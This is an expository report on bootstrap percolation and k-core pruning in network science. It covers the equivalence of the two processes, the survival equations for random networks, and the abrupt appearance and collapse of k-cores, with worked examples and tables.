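# Bootstrap percolation and k-core pruning: abrupt transitions in threshold dynamics on networks

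## Threshold rules, pruning and random networks

Bootstrap percolation and k-core pruning are models of change on a network in which one neighbour is not enough to switch a member on or keep it in the network. In bootstrap percolation, a member switches on once a fixed number of its neighbours are on. In k-core pruning, a member drops out once too few of its neighbours remain. Both models belong to percolation theory, the study of how far connections reach through a medium whose parts are linked at random. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the theory with the example of a porous stone lying in water. Each pair of adjacent pores connects with some probability, and water reaches the core only if connected pores form a path to it. A forest fire spreads in the same way if one burning tree can ignite any tree beside it.

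In the stone and forest examples, a single contact is enough, but many changes need several. A worker may join a strike only after a few colleagues have joined, and an atom in a magnet may keep its alignment only while enough magnetic atoms surround it. Requiring several contacts instead of one slows the spread. On a large random network, it can also make the final outcome jump from a small share of the members to most of them when the number of initial adopters or the density of links changes very slightly.

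### The two rules

A network consists of nodes joined in pairs by links. Two nodes that share a link are neighbours. The degree d of a node is the number of its neighbours, the mean degree c is the average of d over all nodes, and the degree distribution P(d) is the fraction of nodes with degree d. Since every link has two ends, a network with N nodes and M links has c = 2M/N.

In the activation rule, or threshold contagion, every node is either active or inactive. A fraction f of the nodes, called seeds, starts active; unless stated otherwise, the seeds are chosen at random. An inactive node becomes active as soon as at least r of its neighbours are active, and it then stays active. The process stops when no inactive node has at least r active neighbours. The threshold r may be the same for all nodes or may vary. In a model of opinions by Duncan Watts, for instance, a node becomes active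 when at least a fixed fraction of its neighbours are active, so r grows with the node's degree.

Pruning works in the opposite direction, starting with all nodes present, or with the fraction p of them that survived random damage. It then removes any node with fewer than k remaining neighbours, along with that node's links. Each removal may leave a neighbour with fewer than k, so the check is repeated until no more nodes qualify for removal. What remains is the k-core, which may be empty. It is the largest part of the network in which every node has at least k neighbours inside that part.

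A node can have k neighbours and still not belong to the k-core. In a network of six nodes, suppose that A, B, C and D are all neighbours of one another, E is a neighbour of A, B and F, and F's only neighbour is E. With k = 3, F is the only node with too few neighbours at first. Removing it leaves E, which started with three neighbours, with only two, so E is removed too. A and B each lose a neighbour but still have three, so the 3-core consists of A, B, C and D.

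With r = 2, activation on the same six nodes depends heavily on where the seeds are. If A and F are the seeds, E has two active neighbours and switches. B then switches because A and E are active, and C and D follow. If C and F are the seeds, no other node has more than one active neighbour, so none of them switches.

### Why the order of updates does not matter

Neither rule specifies which node to update first when several qualify, but the order does not affect the final state. To prove this for the activation rule, suppose two runs start from the same seeds, update nodes in different orders, and continue until no more nodes can activate. Suppose also that some nodes end up active in the first run but not in the second, and take the one that activated earliest in the first run. At that moment it had at least r active neighbours, all of which were seeds or had activated before it, so they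 are all active at the end of the second run too. The node could therefore still activate in the second run, which contradicts the assumption that the second run was complete. Hence every node active at the end of the first run is also active at the end of the second, and the same argument with the runs exchanged shows that the two final sets are identical.

Pruning gives the same result regardless of the order in which nodes are removed. If two runs ended differently, one would have removed a node that the other kept. The first such node had fewer than k neighbours left when it was removed. The other run also removed every neighbour that the node had lost by then, so the node would have fewer than k neighbours at the end of that run too, and should have been removed. A similar argument shows that pruning leaves the whole k-core. If every member of a group has at least k neighbours within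 the group, no member can be the first to be removed.

The proof uses two properties of the rules: changes are permanent, and an additional active neighbour can only help a node to activate (in pruning, an additional missing neighbour can only push a node out). If either property is missing, the final state can depend on the order of updates. This happens, for example, if people abandon a fashion once too many others have taken it up. Even when both properties hold, the update schedule affects how long the process takes and how the active share grows along the way.

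Because nodes can be removed in any order, the computation is fast. A program stores each node's count of remaining neighbours and keeps a list of the nodes whose count is below k. When it removes a node, it subtracts one from the count of each neighbour and adds any neighbour that has just fallen below k to the list. Each node is removed at most once, so the number of subtractions cannot exceed twice the number of links. For a million nodes with a mean degree of ten, that is at most ten million subtractions. Kong, Shi and colleagues, in *k-core*, a review of the theory and its applications, give this linear running time as one reason the method is widely used. Activation can be computed equally fast, with counts that go up instead of down.

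### How the names came about

The term "bootstrap percolation" is confusing because its meaning has changed. It goes back to a 1979 paper by Chalupa, Leath and Reich, who filled the sites of a lattice at random and then repeatedly removed every occupied site with fewer than a given number of occupied neighbours. This process would now be described as random damage followed by k-core pruning. Shukla (2009), in *Dynamics of bootstrap percolation*, recounts that the model was meant for magnets in which non-magnetic impurities weaken and finally destroy the magnetic order. Adler and Lev, in *Bootstrap Percolation*, point to a 1975 forerunner by Pollak and Riess, based on the same idea that an atom takes part in an ordered state only if enough neighbouring atoms are present.

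Adler and Aharony (1988) studied growth under the name diffusion percolation. In *Diffusion percolation. I. Infinite time limit and bootstrap percolation*, a random walker, or "ant", moves on clusters of occupied sites and may step off them and add new sites when certain conditions hold. One application was fluid advancing through cracked rock. Without the walker, this is close to what most authors now mean by activation from seeds. Adler and Aharony showed that some versions of their model correspond one to one with bootstrap percolation in the removal sense.

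Later authors applied the older name, bootstrap percolation, to the growth process. In *Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks*, Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) credit Chalupa, Leath and Reich with introducing bootstrap percolation, but describe activation from seeds as the standard process. Li and colleagues note that the term referred to the k-core model in the early literature and now generally refers to activation. The change has some basis, because the two rules are equivalent when their thresholds match node by node, as *Insights into bootstrap percolation* (2018) explains for random networks.

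The term "k-core" came from sociology. Researchers wanted to measure how cohesive a social group is, and the usual measure, the density of links, had known weaknesses. Seidman (1983), in *Network structure and minimum degree*, proposed the minimum degree instead. Requiring each member to have at least one neighbour inside the group, then two, then three, yields a nested sequence of subnetworks, each more cohesive than the one before. Mathematicians had come close to the same concept earlier, and Kong and colleagues trace it to the "coloring number" that Erdős and Hajnal defined in 1966 and the "degeneracy" of Lick and White in 1970. The degeneracy of a network is the largest k for which its k-core is not empty.

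The symbols vary, as the names do. Baxter and colleagues write k for the activation threshold, and Adler and Lev write m for the removal threshold. This report uses r for activation and k for pruning, as above, to keep the two distinct.

### The random network

Lattices suit magnets, but social and technical networks have no such regular layout, and the exact theory of threshold processes is simplest on a network with no layout at all. The standard case is the Erdős–Rényi network: N nodes, with a link between each pair with the same small probability, independently of all other pairs. A close variant scatters a fixed number of links at random over all the pairs, and for large N the two agree. If the link probability is c/(N − 1), the mean degree is c, and as N grows the degree distribution approaches the Poisson form

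P(d) = e^(−c) c^d / d!

With c = 5, about 17.5 per cent of the nodes have exactly five neighbours and about 12.5 per cent have fewer than three. Only about two nodes in ten thousand have fifteen or more, so the network has no real hubs.

Other degree distributions need a different construction, the configuration model, which Baxter and colleagues use. Each node receives a number of link ends drawn from the chosen distribution, and pairing all the ends at random then creates the links. The model can include scale-free networks, in which P(d) falls off only as a power of d and a few nodes have very high degrees. These hubs can change the results considerably.

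Following a randomly chosen link tends to lead to a node with more links than average. A node with ten links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with one, so the node reached has degree d with probability dP(d)/c. The theory depends on how many other links that node has, because influence from elsewhere can reach it through them. In an Erdős–Rényi network, this number also follows the Poisson distribution with mean c.

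Short loops are rare in such a network. There are about N³/6 ways to choose three nodes, and each trio forms a triangle with probability close to (c/N)³. The expected number of triangles is therefore about c³/6 regardless of the network's size, or about 21 when c = 5. The same calculation gives about c^l/(2l) loops of length l. In a network of a million nodes with c = 5, fewer than 2,000 nodes on average lie on any loop of length five or less. Long loops are common, but the neighborhood of nearly every node looks like a tree.

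This property, local tree-likeness, makes exact calculation possible. If the neighbours of a node have no short connection to one another except through that node, then what happens on each branch is independent of the others, and their probabilities multiply. Where short loops are common, two branches may lead back to the same node, and the simple equations no longer hold, as Li and colleagues explain. Friends of one person often know each other, so the random network is an idealisation of a social network, though a reasonable starting point.

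### Three kinds of transition

Nodes that can reach one another along links form a component. A giant component contains a fixed share of all nodes however large the network is. In an Erdős–Rényi network of N nodes with mean degree below 1, the largest component has only about log N nodes, a vanishing share of the network. With mean degree above 1, there is exactly one giant component, and all the others remain tiny. The nodes that end up active, or that survive pruning, can also form a giant component among themselves.

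A transition is continuous if the outcome grows from zero at the critical point without a jump. The giant component grows this way. *Explosive phenomena in complex networks* (D'Souza, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2019) gives its size just above the critical point. In terms of the mean degree c, it contains a share of about 2(c − 1) of all nodes, which is about 2 per cent at c = 1.01 and zero at c = 1. The wetting of the porous stone is a physical example. Continuous transitions can also be detected in advance, because the average size of the component around a randomly chosen node grows without limit as the network approaches the critical point.

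At a first-order transition the outcome jumps. When water boils at 100 °C and normal pressure, for example, a litre of it turns into more than 1,600 litres of steam, and no intermediate density is stable. Typically, both phases can also exist side by side, as water and steam do in a kettle, and the transition point can depend on the direction of approach, which is known as hysteresis. Very clean water, for instance, can stay liquid when cooled well below 0 °C, the temperature at which ice melts. Ordinary first-order transitions lack the ever-growing fluctuations of continuous transitions.

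A hybrid transition, which some authors call mixed or mixed-order, combines a jump with such fluctuations. Jamming is a physical example. When frictionless spheres in a computer simulation are packed more and more tightly, the average number of contacts per sphere jumps from zero to about six at the moment the packing becomes rigid, and with further compression it rises as the square root of the added density. Physicists have used k-cores as models of jamming, and the square root turns up there as well. For activation from seeds, Baxter and colleagues find that just below the critical seed fraction f_c the active share S follows

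S(f) = S(f_c) − a (f_c − f)^(1/2)

with a a positive constant, and that S then jumps at f_c. The slope of this curve becomes infinite at the edge, so equal additions of seeds have larger and larger effects before the jump. Over the same range the avalanches, meaning all the changes that follow from changing one node, grow without limit on average. D'Souza and colleagues count k-core percolation among the first-order transitions. That is correct as to the jump but omits the fluctuations, and any hope of a warning rests on the fluctuations.

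All three definitions strictly apply only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite network the outcome changes by whole nodes, and a very steep continuous rise can look like a jump. Such a rise misled researchers in 2009, when a model of network growth produced a transition so abrupt that it was named "explosive percolation". In this model, links compete to be added in a way that delays the giant component. D'Souza and colleagues report that the transition later proved to be continuous in the infinite limit, with a very unusual dependence on network size.

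## Why spreading and pruning are the same process

Pruning depends on how many of a node's neighbours are still present, and activation depends on how many have already switched. Every neighbour is in one group or the other, so subtracting either count from the node's degree gives the other. A pruning rule is therefore also an activation rule, with a threshold that depends on the node's degree.

### The threshold relation

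Consider a node that had d neighbours before any damage, and let n be the number of those neighbours that have changed so far. In pruning, "changed" means removed; in activation, it means active. The node has d − n unchanged neighbours left, and pruning removes it when

d − n < k

Both sides are whole numbers, so this is the same condition as

d − n ≤ k − 1

Adding n to both sides and subtracting k − 1 gives

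n ≥ d − k + 1

The node drops out exactly when at least d − k + 1 of its neighbours have dropped out. This is the activation rule with threshold

r = d − k + 1

Solving for k gives k = d − r + 1, which turns any activation rule into a pruning rule.

The inequality concerns one node at one moment. To extend it to the whole process, we can run both rules on the same network in rounds, changing every node that qualifies in each round. We take the seeds of the activation process to be the nodes that random damage removes before pruning, so f = 1 − p. The two sets of changed nodes are then identical at the start. If they are identical after some round, every other node has the same n in both processes, so the same nodes qualify in the next round. The sets therefore stay identical in every round, and the nodes that never activate are the k-core. This holds for any network, including a lattice,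 a handful of nodes or a large random network.

Some nodes have fewer than k neighbours at the start. Their threshold r is zero or negative, so they activate without any active neighbours, like additional seeds. *A Central Limit Theorem for Diffusion in Sparse Random Graphs* (Amini, Bayraktar and Chakraborty, 2021) sets the threshold of all such nodes to zero, which has the same effect. In an Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree 5, pruning with k = 3 therefore corresponds to activation with an eighth of the nodes already active at the start, even without damage. These extra seeds are the nodes with the fewest links rather than a random sample. Conversely, a node with fewer than r neighbours can activate only if it is a seed. Its k in the pruning version is zero or negative, so pruning never removes it.

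Damage has opposite effects in the two processes. In pruning, damage starts the collapse, so damaged nodes correspond to seeds. Baxter and colleagues also apply damage to networks before activation. These damaged nodes cannot activate or help their neighbours activate, so they slow the spread. Their counterparts in pruning would be nodes that are never removed, however many neighbours they lose.

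### A seven-node example

A network of seven nodes has the links AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD, EA, EB, EF, FD and FG. A, B and D have four neighbours each, C, E and F have three, and G has one. With k = 3 the relation becomes r = d − 2, so the activation threshold is 2 for A, B and D, 1 for C, E and F, and −1 for G. The table gives each node's counts just before it changes, or at the end if it never does.

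| Node | Changes in round | Neighbours left (needs 3 to stay) | Changed neighbours | Threshold r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1 (F) | 0 | −1 |
| F | 2 | 2 (D, E) | 1 (G) | 1 |
| E | 3 | 2 (A, B) | 1 (F) | 1 |
| A | never | 3 (B, C, D) | 1 (E) | 2 |
| B | never | 3 (A, C, D) | 1 (E) | 2 |
| C | never | 3 (A, B, D) | 0 | 1 |
| D | never | 3 (A, B, C) | 1 (F) | 2 |

Pruning removes G, F and E in turn. In the activation version, G switches on by itself, F reaches its threshold of 1 because G is active, and E then reaches its threshold because F is active. Both processes stop there. A, B, C and D each still have three unpruned neighbours, which is equivalent to each being one active neighbour short of its threshold.

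Removing C leaves A, B and D with two neighbours each, so they drop out together in the next round. In activation, C becomes a seed. A and B then have two active neighbours, C and E, and D has C and F, so all three activate at once. The loss of one node empties the core because every member was a marginal node, with exactly the support it needed.

### Other models with the same rule

*Equivalence of several generalized percolation models on networks* (Miller, 2016) extends the argument beyond pruning. It starts from a general form of Watts's threshold model, in which each node has a random threshold whose distribution may depend on the node's degree. Several other models are special cases, each given by a particular choice of thresholds.

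Site percolation keeps each node with probability p and deletes it otherwise. A threshold process reproduces this if each node with d neighbours has threshold 0 with probability p and threshold d + 1 otherwise. Nodes with threshold 0 activate immediately, while nodes with threshold d + 1 never activate because they have too few neighbours. The active nodes are then exactly the ones that site percolation keeps. In k-core pruning, the threshold is d − k + 1. In ordinary bootstrap percolation, it is 0 for the seeds and a fixed r for all other nodes.

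Miller follows pruning and activation side by side on two real social networks, the members of a karate club and a community of dolphins. In the dolphin example, a node's threshold is a third of its degree, rounded down. A dolphin with seven companions activates once two of them are active, and is pruned once fewer than six of them remain. Dolphins with one or two companions have a threshold of zero, so they change in the first step of both processes.

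The generalized epidemic process is also a threshold process, but its thresholds are random. The first infected neighbour infects a node with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ if the first failed, and so on. Suppose that p₁ is 0.1 and all later probabilities are 0.5. The probability that the first contact infects the node is then 0.1, that the second does is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and that the third does is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225. Instead of drawing a random number at each contact, one can use these probabilities to draw in advance the number of the contact that will infect the node, and make that number the node's threshold. Both methods give the node the same probability of infection at each contact.

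The same approach works for networks in which an active node influences each neighbour only with some probability T. A node that needs one successful influence may need several active neighbours before one succeeds, and giving it a larger random threshold has the same effect. Miller concludes that adding T does not enlarge the range of possible outcomes.

Bond percolation, which deletes links instead of nodes, corresponds less closely to a threshold process. If it keeps each link with probability p, the component around a chosen node has the same distribution as the set that activates from that node when every other node draws threshold τ with probability p(1 − p)^(τ−1). But each run finds only one component, so finding the rest requires picking a new starting node among those still inactive and running the process again. Among the remaining models, Miller considers it a matter of taste which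 one to call basic.

### The equations for random networks

Theorists usually analyze random networks using probabilities instead of following individual nodes. *Insights into bootstrap percolation*, by Matías Di Muro, Lucas Valdez and colleagues, shows that the equations for the two processes can also be transformed into each other, for any degree distribution and any distribution of thresholds. The node-by-node argument already guarantees that the final sets match, but the derivation also lets theorists convert a formula for one process into a formula for the other.

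Let K(j | d) be the probability that a node of degree d has a pruning threshold of at most j, and R(j | d) the probability that its activation threshold is at most j. Since k = d − r + 1, the pruning threshold is at most j exactly when r is at least d − j + 1, that is, when r is not at most d − j. Hence

K(j | d) = 1 − R(d − j | d)

Next, follow a random link from a node that has not changed, and let Y be the probability that the node at the far end survives pruning. It must escape the initial damage, and enough of its other d − 1 neighbours must survive. The near node counts as one supporter, so j surviving others provide support of j + 1. With C(m, j) for the number of ways to choose j items out of m,

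Y = p Σ_d [dP(d)/c] Σ_j C(d − 1, j) K(j + 1 | d) Y^j (1 − Y)^(d−1−j)

Now replace K(j + 1 | d) by 1 − R(d − 1 − j | d), and write i = d − 1 − j for the number of other neighbours that have dropped out. The binomial probabilities add up to one, which leaves

1 − Y = f + (1 − f) Σ_d [dP(d)/c] Σ_i C(d − 1, i) R(i | d) (1 − Y)^i Y^(d−1−i)

This is the activation equation for Z, the probability that a random link leads to a node that is a seed or has enough active neighbours, not counting the node at the near end of the link. So Z = 1 − Y. The same substitution shows that the active share of all nodes is one minus the surviving share. Baxter and colleagues explain that if the activation equation has several solutions, the correct Z is the smallest. The correct Y is therefore the largest.

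A network in which every node has three neighbours makes the result easy to check. With r = 2, the relation gives k = 2, and the equations shrink to

Z = f + (1 − f)Z² and Y = (1 − f)[1 − (1 − Y)²]

For f below one half, the first gives Z = f/(1 − f) and the second gives Y = (1 − 2f)/(1 − f), which add up to one. With 10 per cent seeds, Z is 1/9 and Y is 8/9. Di Muro and colleagues also simulated both processes on Erdős–Rényi networks of a million nodes with mean degree 8 and widely varying thresholds. The surviving share in pruning matched one minus the active share in spreading.

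Such translations let theorists reuse existing proofs. Janson (2008), in *On percolation in random graphs with given vertex degrees*, treats activation on random networks with equal degrees as a variation of the k-core problem and proves earlier results by Balogh and Pittel more simply. The method replaces each damaged node of degree d with d nodes that have one link each. For k of 2 or more, pruning removes these single-link nodes anyway, so the k-core stays the same. This turns the damaged network into an undamaged one with a different degree distribution, to which known theorems apply.

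Amini and colleagues treat activation as a removal process, deleting a node of degree d and threshold r once at most d − r of its neighbours remain inactive. They prove that in a network of N nodes, the final number of active nodes has fluctuations of order √N with a bell-shaped distribution. Others had obtained this result for the k-core, and the proof extends it to mixed thresholds. The theorem assumes that very high degrees are rare and that the underlying equation has a stable solution. The second condition fails at the jump.

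### Equal thresholds and unequal degrees

The relation r = d − k + 1 includes the degree d, so a uniform r corresponds to a uniform k only if all nodes have the same degree, as they do in regular lattices. On a square lattice wrapped into a torus to remove its boundary, every site has four neighbours, so the 3-core consists of the sites that stay inactive when r = 2. Hartarsky and Lichev (2025) use this correspondence in *Explosive appearance of cores and bootstrap percolation on lattices*, where they write their proofs for activation and leave the translation to cores to the reader. On the triangular lattice, where sites have six neighbours, their threshold of r = 3 corresponds to the 4-core.

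When degrees are unequal, the nodes with the most neighbours are the easiest to switch under a uniform activation threshold r and the hardest to remove under a uniform pruning threshold k. With r = 2, a node with twenty neighbours switches as soon as two of them have switched. In pruning terms, it stays only while at least nineteen of its neighbours stay, whereas a node with three neighbours needs only two. With k = 3, the node with twenty neighbours can lose seventeen of them and remain, but the node with three drops out at the first loss. A critical value for the k-core of an Erdős–Rényi network therefore does not carry over to activation with a uniform threshold on the same network, even though an exact counterpart with mixed thresholds always exists.

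Rules based on fractions avoid this problem. Suppose people join a movement once more than half of their contacts have joined. Under the corresponding pruning rule, people stay outside as long as at least half of their contacts are outside, however many contacts they have. Di Muro and colleagues use this pair of rules to illustrate the mapping on a small random network. Watts's original rule, which uses a fixed fraction as the threshold, also has a pruning counterpart with a fixed fraction.

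The mapping also requires changes to be permanent. Pruning never restores a node, so active nodes in the corresponding spreading process must never switch off. If strikers return to work when support around them falls, theorems about k-cores do not apply to the strike. Miller makes the same restriction, allowing a node to pass through several states but never to return to an earlier one.

### Why some authors found a difference

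Physicists had known of one-to-one correspondences between growth and removal since Adler and Aharony's work in 1988, yet several later papers stress that the two processes differ. Baxter's group made this point in its work on bootstrap percolation and developed it in *Heterogeneous-k-core versus Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks* (2010). It introduces a k-core in which a fraction f of the nodes have threshold 1 and the rest have a threshold k of at least 3. It compares the nodes that survive pruning with the nodes that become active when a fraction f are seeds and the others need k active neighbours. The two sets differ, which the group took as a sign that neither process maps onto the other.

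The sets differ because survivors can support one another. In the seven-node network, A, B, C and D survive pruning with k = 3. In activation with r = 3, none of them switches on without seeds. Even if A and B are seeds, C and D stay inactive because each has only two active neighbours. Li and colleagues similarly explain that active clusters must grow from seeds, whereas a compact cluster can survive pruning without any.

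With equal thresholds, the active nodes are nearly always a subset of the survivors. Every active node, except a seed without an active neighbour, has at least as many active neighbours as its threshold requires, so pruning would keep all of these nodes. The survivors may include many more nodes, and this difference between spreading from the seeds and pruning from the full network causes the hysteresis that Baxter's group describes.

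None of this contradicts the mapping, which pairs active nodes with removed ones and replaces k by d − k + 1. Baxter's group paired active nodes with surviving ones and kept the same threshold for both. In its equations, a node at the end of a link therefore needs k − 1 further surviving neighbours to stay, but k further active neighbours to switch on. Miller points this out in reply and notes that the inactive nodes of bootstrap percolation can show any behaviour that occurs in a heterogeneous k-core. The group was right about mutual support but wrong to conclude that the processes cannot be translated into each other. That conclusion persisted, and the review *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) still lists the different final states as a distinction between the models.

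### Giant components

The active and surviving shares add up to one, but the sizes of their giant components do not. A giant component depends on the links within a set, so two complementary sets can both have one, and either can also contain many small clusters. In the three-neighbour network with r = 2 and 10 per cent seeds, about 13 per cent of the nodes end up active, all of them in small clusters. The other 87 per cent are inactive and, apart from a vanishing share, form one giant component, so the giant components together cover only about 87 per cent of the network. With 25 per cent seeds, both sets have a giant component. The giant component of the inactive nodes in spreading is also that of the survivors in pruning, because the two sets contain the same nodes with the same links among them.

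The formula for the active giant component needed a correction. Baxter and colleagues calculated the component's size by following links outwards from an active node and counting a link only if the node at the far end was a seed or had at least r other active neighbours. This condition is right for calculating the active share, because without it the equation would include pairs of nodes that never activate because each needs the other to activate first. However, the condition is too strict for finding components. Suppose a node V has threshold 2 and its only active neighbours are two seeds, U and W. All three end up active and connected, but a calculation that starts at U leaves out the link to V because V would not have become active without U.

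Di Muro and colleagues correct the formula by distinguishing two kinds of link that lead to the giant component. Let α be the probability that a random link leads there through a node that would be active even if the node at the near end were inactive. Let β be the probability that it leads there through a node with exactly r − 1 other active neighbours, which activates if the near node is active. Both kinds of node can reach the giant component through links of either kind, so α and β satisfy two coupled equations. Setting β to zero gives the earlier formula.

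In the three-neighbour network with r = 2, the giant active component appears at a seed fraction of 1/8 according to the corrected equations, but at 1/4 according to the earlier formula. At f = 1/4, about 44 per cent of the nodes are active. The corrected equations put about 43 per cent of all nodes in the giant active component, whereas the earlier formula gives zero. Baxter's group had not compared its formula with simulations. Di Muro and colleagues did so on networks of a million nodes, and the results agreed with the corrected equations. Pruning needed no such correction, because two surviving neighbours support each other and the original calculation accounts for this.

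The earlier formula therefore underestimates the size of the giant active component, and the earlier phase diagram shows this component first appearing at too high a seed fraction. Baxter and colleagues still correctly located the jump in the active share, because its position depends only on the equation for Z.

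## How the k-core of a random network appears and vanishes at once

An Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree 3.3 almost certainly has no 3-core, but one with mean degree 3.4 has a 3-core that contains more than a third of all nodes. Both outcomes follow from one equation for the node at the end of a random link, and the shape of the equation's two sides explains the jump.

### The condition for survival

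As before, Y is the probability that a random link from a node that survives pruning leads to another survivor. The node at the far end already has one surviving neighbour, so it needs at least k − 1 others.

In an Erdős–Rényi network the number of further neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean c. If each of them survives independently with probability Y, the number of survivors also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean cY. Hence

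Y = P(Poisson(cY) ≥ k − 1)

where P(Poisson(m) ≥ j) is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean m is at least j. With x = cY, the average number of supporters, this becomes

x = c · P(Poisson(x) ≥ k − 1)

A node picked at random, without following a link, has no supporter in advance and needs k of them. The k-core's share of all nodes is therefore

M = P(Poisson(x) ≥ k)

Y can be measured from the network's links. A link lies inside the core exactly when the nodes at both ends each have at least k − 1 other supporters, which has probability Y². Y is therefore the square root of the share of links inside the core, as Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2006) point out in *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks*.

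The equation always has the solution x = 0, which means no core. If it has others, the largest is the correct one. To see why, Pittel, Spencer and Wormald (1996), in *Sudden emergence of a giant k-core in a random graph*, consider pruning in rounds on a random tree. Before the first round every node is present, so Y starts at 1. Putting the current Y into the right-hand side of the equation gives its value after the next round. With k = 3 and c = 5, Y falls to 0.960, then 0.952, and settles at 0.950. With c = 3, it falls to 0.801, 0.692, 0.614 and continues down to zero. Because Y starts at 1 and only falls, it converges to the largest solution.

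### Where the two curves touch

If we plot both sides of the equation for x, the left side is the diagonal. For k = 3, the right side is c[1 − e^(−x)(1 + x)], an S-shaped curve that starts flat, climbs, and levels off at height c. It starts flat because a node needs two further supporters and rarely has them when x is small, so the curve at first rises only as cx²/2.

Increasing c stretches the curve upwards. For small c, the curve stays below the diagonal everywhere except at zero, so the network has no core. At one particular c, it touches the diagonal at a point well away from zero. Beyond that value, it crosses the diagonal twice, and the upper crossing gives the core. The largest solution therefore jumps from zero to a positive value.

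Solving the equation for c locates the touching point. For k = 3,

c = x / [1 − e^(−x)(1 + x)]

This expression grows without limit both as x approaches zero and as x becomes large, so it has a minimum in between, and no smaller c allows a core. Setting the derivative to zero gives

e^x = 1 + x + x²

The positive solution is x ≈ 1.793. At this point the formula for c simplifies to e^x/x, which is about 6.009/1.793 = 3.351. The share of nodes in the 3-core when it first appears simplifies to x²e^(−x)/2, or about 0.268. In their simulations for *Critical behavior of k-core percolation*, Lee, Jo and Kahng (2018) use the more precise values 3.35091887 for the threshold and 0.267581 for the jump.

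The same calculation for other k gives the values below.

| k | x at the touching point | Critical mean degree c_k | Core's share of nodes at its birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.793 | 3.351 | 26.8% |
| 4 | 3.384 | 5.149 | 43.8% |
| 5 | 4.881 | 6.799 | 53.8% |
| 6 | 6.322 | 8.365 | 60.5% |
| 7 | 7.725 | 9.875 | 65.2% |

For k = 5, Pittel and colleagues give a threshold average degree c_k of 6.81 and a core containing a fraction 0.55 of the nodes when it first appears, both slightly higher than their formula yields. For large k, they give c_k as roughly k + √(k log k). For k ≥ 3, the threshold is above k, so a k-core appears only once nodes average more than k links.

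The case k = 2 differs because a node needs only one further supporter. The right-hand side is then c(1 − e^(−x)), which has slope c at the origin and bends downwards. It meets the diagonal away from zero only if c exceeds 1, and just above c = 1 the crossing is close to zero, at x ≈ 2(c − 1). The 2-core therefore grows continuously from zero, as a fraction of about 2(c − 1)² of the nodes. At c = 1.01 it contains 0.02 per cent of the nodes, compared with 2 per cent for the giant component, which appears at the same threshold. Support can pass along a chain of nodes when k = 2, but when k = 3 every node along the way needs support from two further directions, which a sparse set of survivors cannot provide.

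### Collapse under random damage

Random damage runs through the same threshold from the other side. If only a fraction p of the nodes survive the damage, any two survivors still share a link with the original probability, so the survivors form an Erdős–Rényi network of pN nodes with mean degree cp. In terms of the original network,

Y = p · P(Poisson(cY) ≥ k − 1) and M = p · P(Poisson(cY) ≥ k)

The core disappears when p falls to c_k/c. For the 3-core of a network with mean degree 5, this critical value is 3.3509/5, or about 0.6702.

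| Surviving fraction p | Mean degree among survivors | 3-core, share of original nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 85.3% |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 70.2% |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 53.2% |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 31.6% |
| 0.68 | 3.40 | 25.0% |
| 0.6702 (critical) | 3.351 | 17.9% |
| 0.67 | 3.35 | 0 |

Removing the first tenth of the nodes shrinks the core by 15 percentage points. Near the end, removing one more percentage point of nodes, from 68 per cent left to the critical value, shrinks it by another 7 points. The remaining 17.9 per cent then disappears all at once, so no core is left when exactly 67 per cent of the nodes remain.

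When nodes are removed at random, the most tightly connected cores, those with the highest k, collapse first because their nodes need the most neighbours and have few to spare. In a network with mean degree 10, the highest core is the 7-core, which contains about three quarters of all nodes. Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes (2006) calculate in *k-core organization of complex networks* that randomly removing about 1.2 per cent of the nodes destroys it. The 3-core of the same network lasts until about 66 per cent of the nodes are gone, and the giant component until 90 per cent.

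Dorogovtsev and colleagues also state the touching condition for any degree distribution. Let G(Y) be the probability that an undamaged node at the end of a link has at least k − 1 further supporters. With damage the condition is Y = pG(Y), or

1/p = G(Y)/Y

A non-zero solution exists as long as 1/p does not exceed the maximum of G(Y)/Y, so the critical p is one divided by that maximum. If the maximum lies at some Y above zero, the core drops from a finite size to zero at the threshold. This always happens for k of 3 or more if the average number of second neighbours is finite, because G(Y)/Y then falls to zero as Y does.

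Hubs can remove the jump in k-core size. When P(d) falls off as d^(−γ) with γ between 2 and 3, the average number of second neighbours grows without limit as the network grows, and G(Y)/Y tends to infinity as Y approaches zero. Every k-core then exists for any p above zero and shrinks smoothly as the damage increases. *The k-core and branching processes* (Riordan, 2007) examines a network on the border of this range, in which nodes i and j share a link with probability proportional to 1/√(ij). This network has a definite threshold for each k of 3 or more, but the core is small just above it.

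A finite network has a largest degree, which restores the jump, though the jump may be tiny. For γ = 2.5, degrees from 1 to 2,000 and no damage, the approximate formulas of Dorogovtsev and colleagues give a highest core of about k = 11, containing less than 0.01 per cent of the nodes. Almost any damage destroys this core, but it has so few nodes that its loss would be hard to notice.

Real networks can depart from these predictions even when the calculation uses their exact degree distribution. Dorogovtsev and colleagues calculated from the degrees in a map of internet routers that the highest core should be the 10-core, containing about 2 per cent of the nodes. Direct pruning of the same map had produced cores up to k = 32. They attribute the difference to correlations between the degrees of neighbouring routers, which the random network lacks.

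### From the tree argument to a theorem

Mathematicians wanted the threshold partly because it helps determine how many colours a network needs if no two neighbours may share one. If a network has no k-core, k colours are enough. Pruning removes every node, and each has fewer than k neighbours left when it is removed. If the nodes are then put back and coloured in reverse order, each has fewer than k coloured neighbours when it returns, so one colour is always free. Chvátal used this to show that Erdős–Rényi networks with mean degree 2.88 almost always need at most three colours.

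That left open the exact threshold and the size of the first core. Tomasz Łuczak addressed the size in *Size and connectivity of the k-core of a random graph* (1992) and related work. According to Pittel and colleagues, he proved that for k of 3 or more, the k-core, if there is one, almost certainly contains at least 0.0002N nodes and stays connected unless at least k of them are removed. This bound was far too low, and Łuczak apparently did not try to improve it, but it ruled out a core that starts small and grows.

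Small cores are absent because they need many short loops. The smallest 3-core consists of four nodes with all six possible links between them. A network of N nodes contains about c⁶/(24N²) such groups on average. For N = 1,000 and c = 3.3, that is about five groups in 100,000 networks. By contrast, any loop is a 2-core, and loops occur below c = 1, so small 2-cores exist there.

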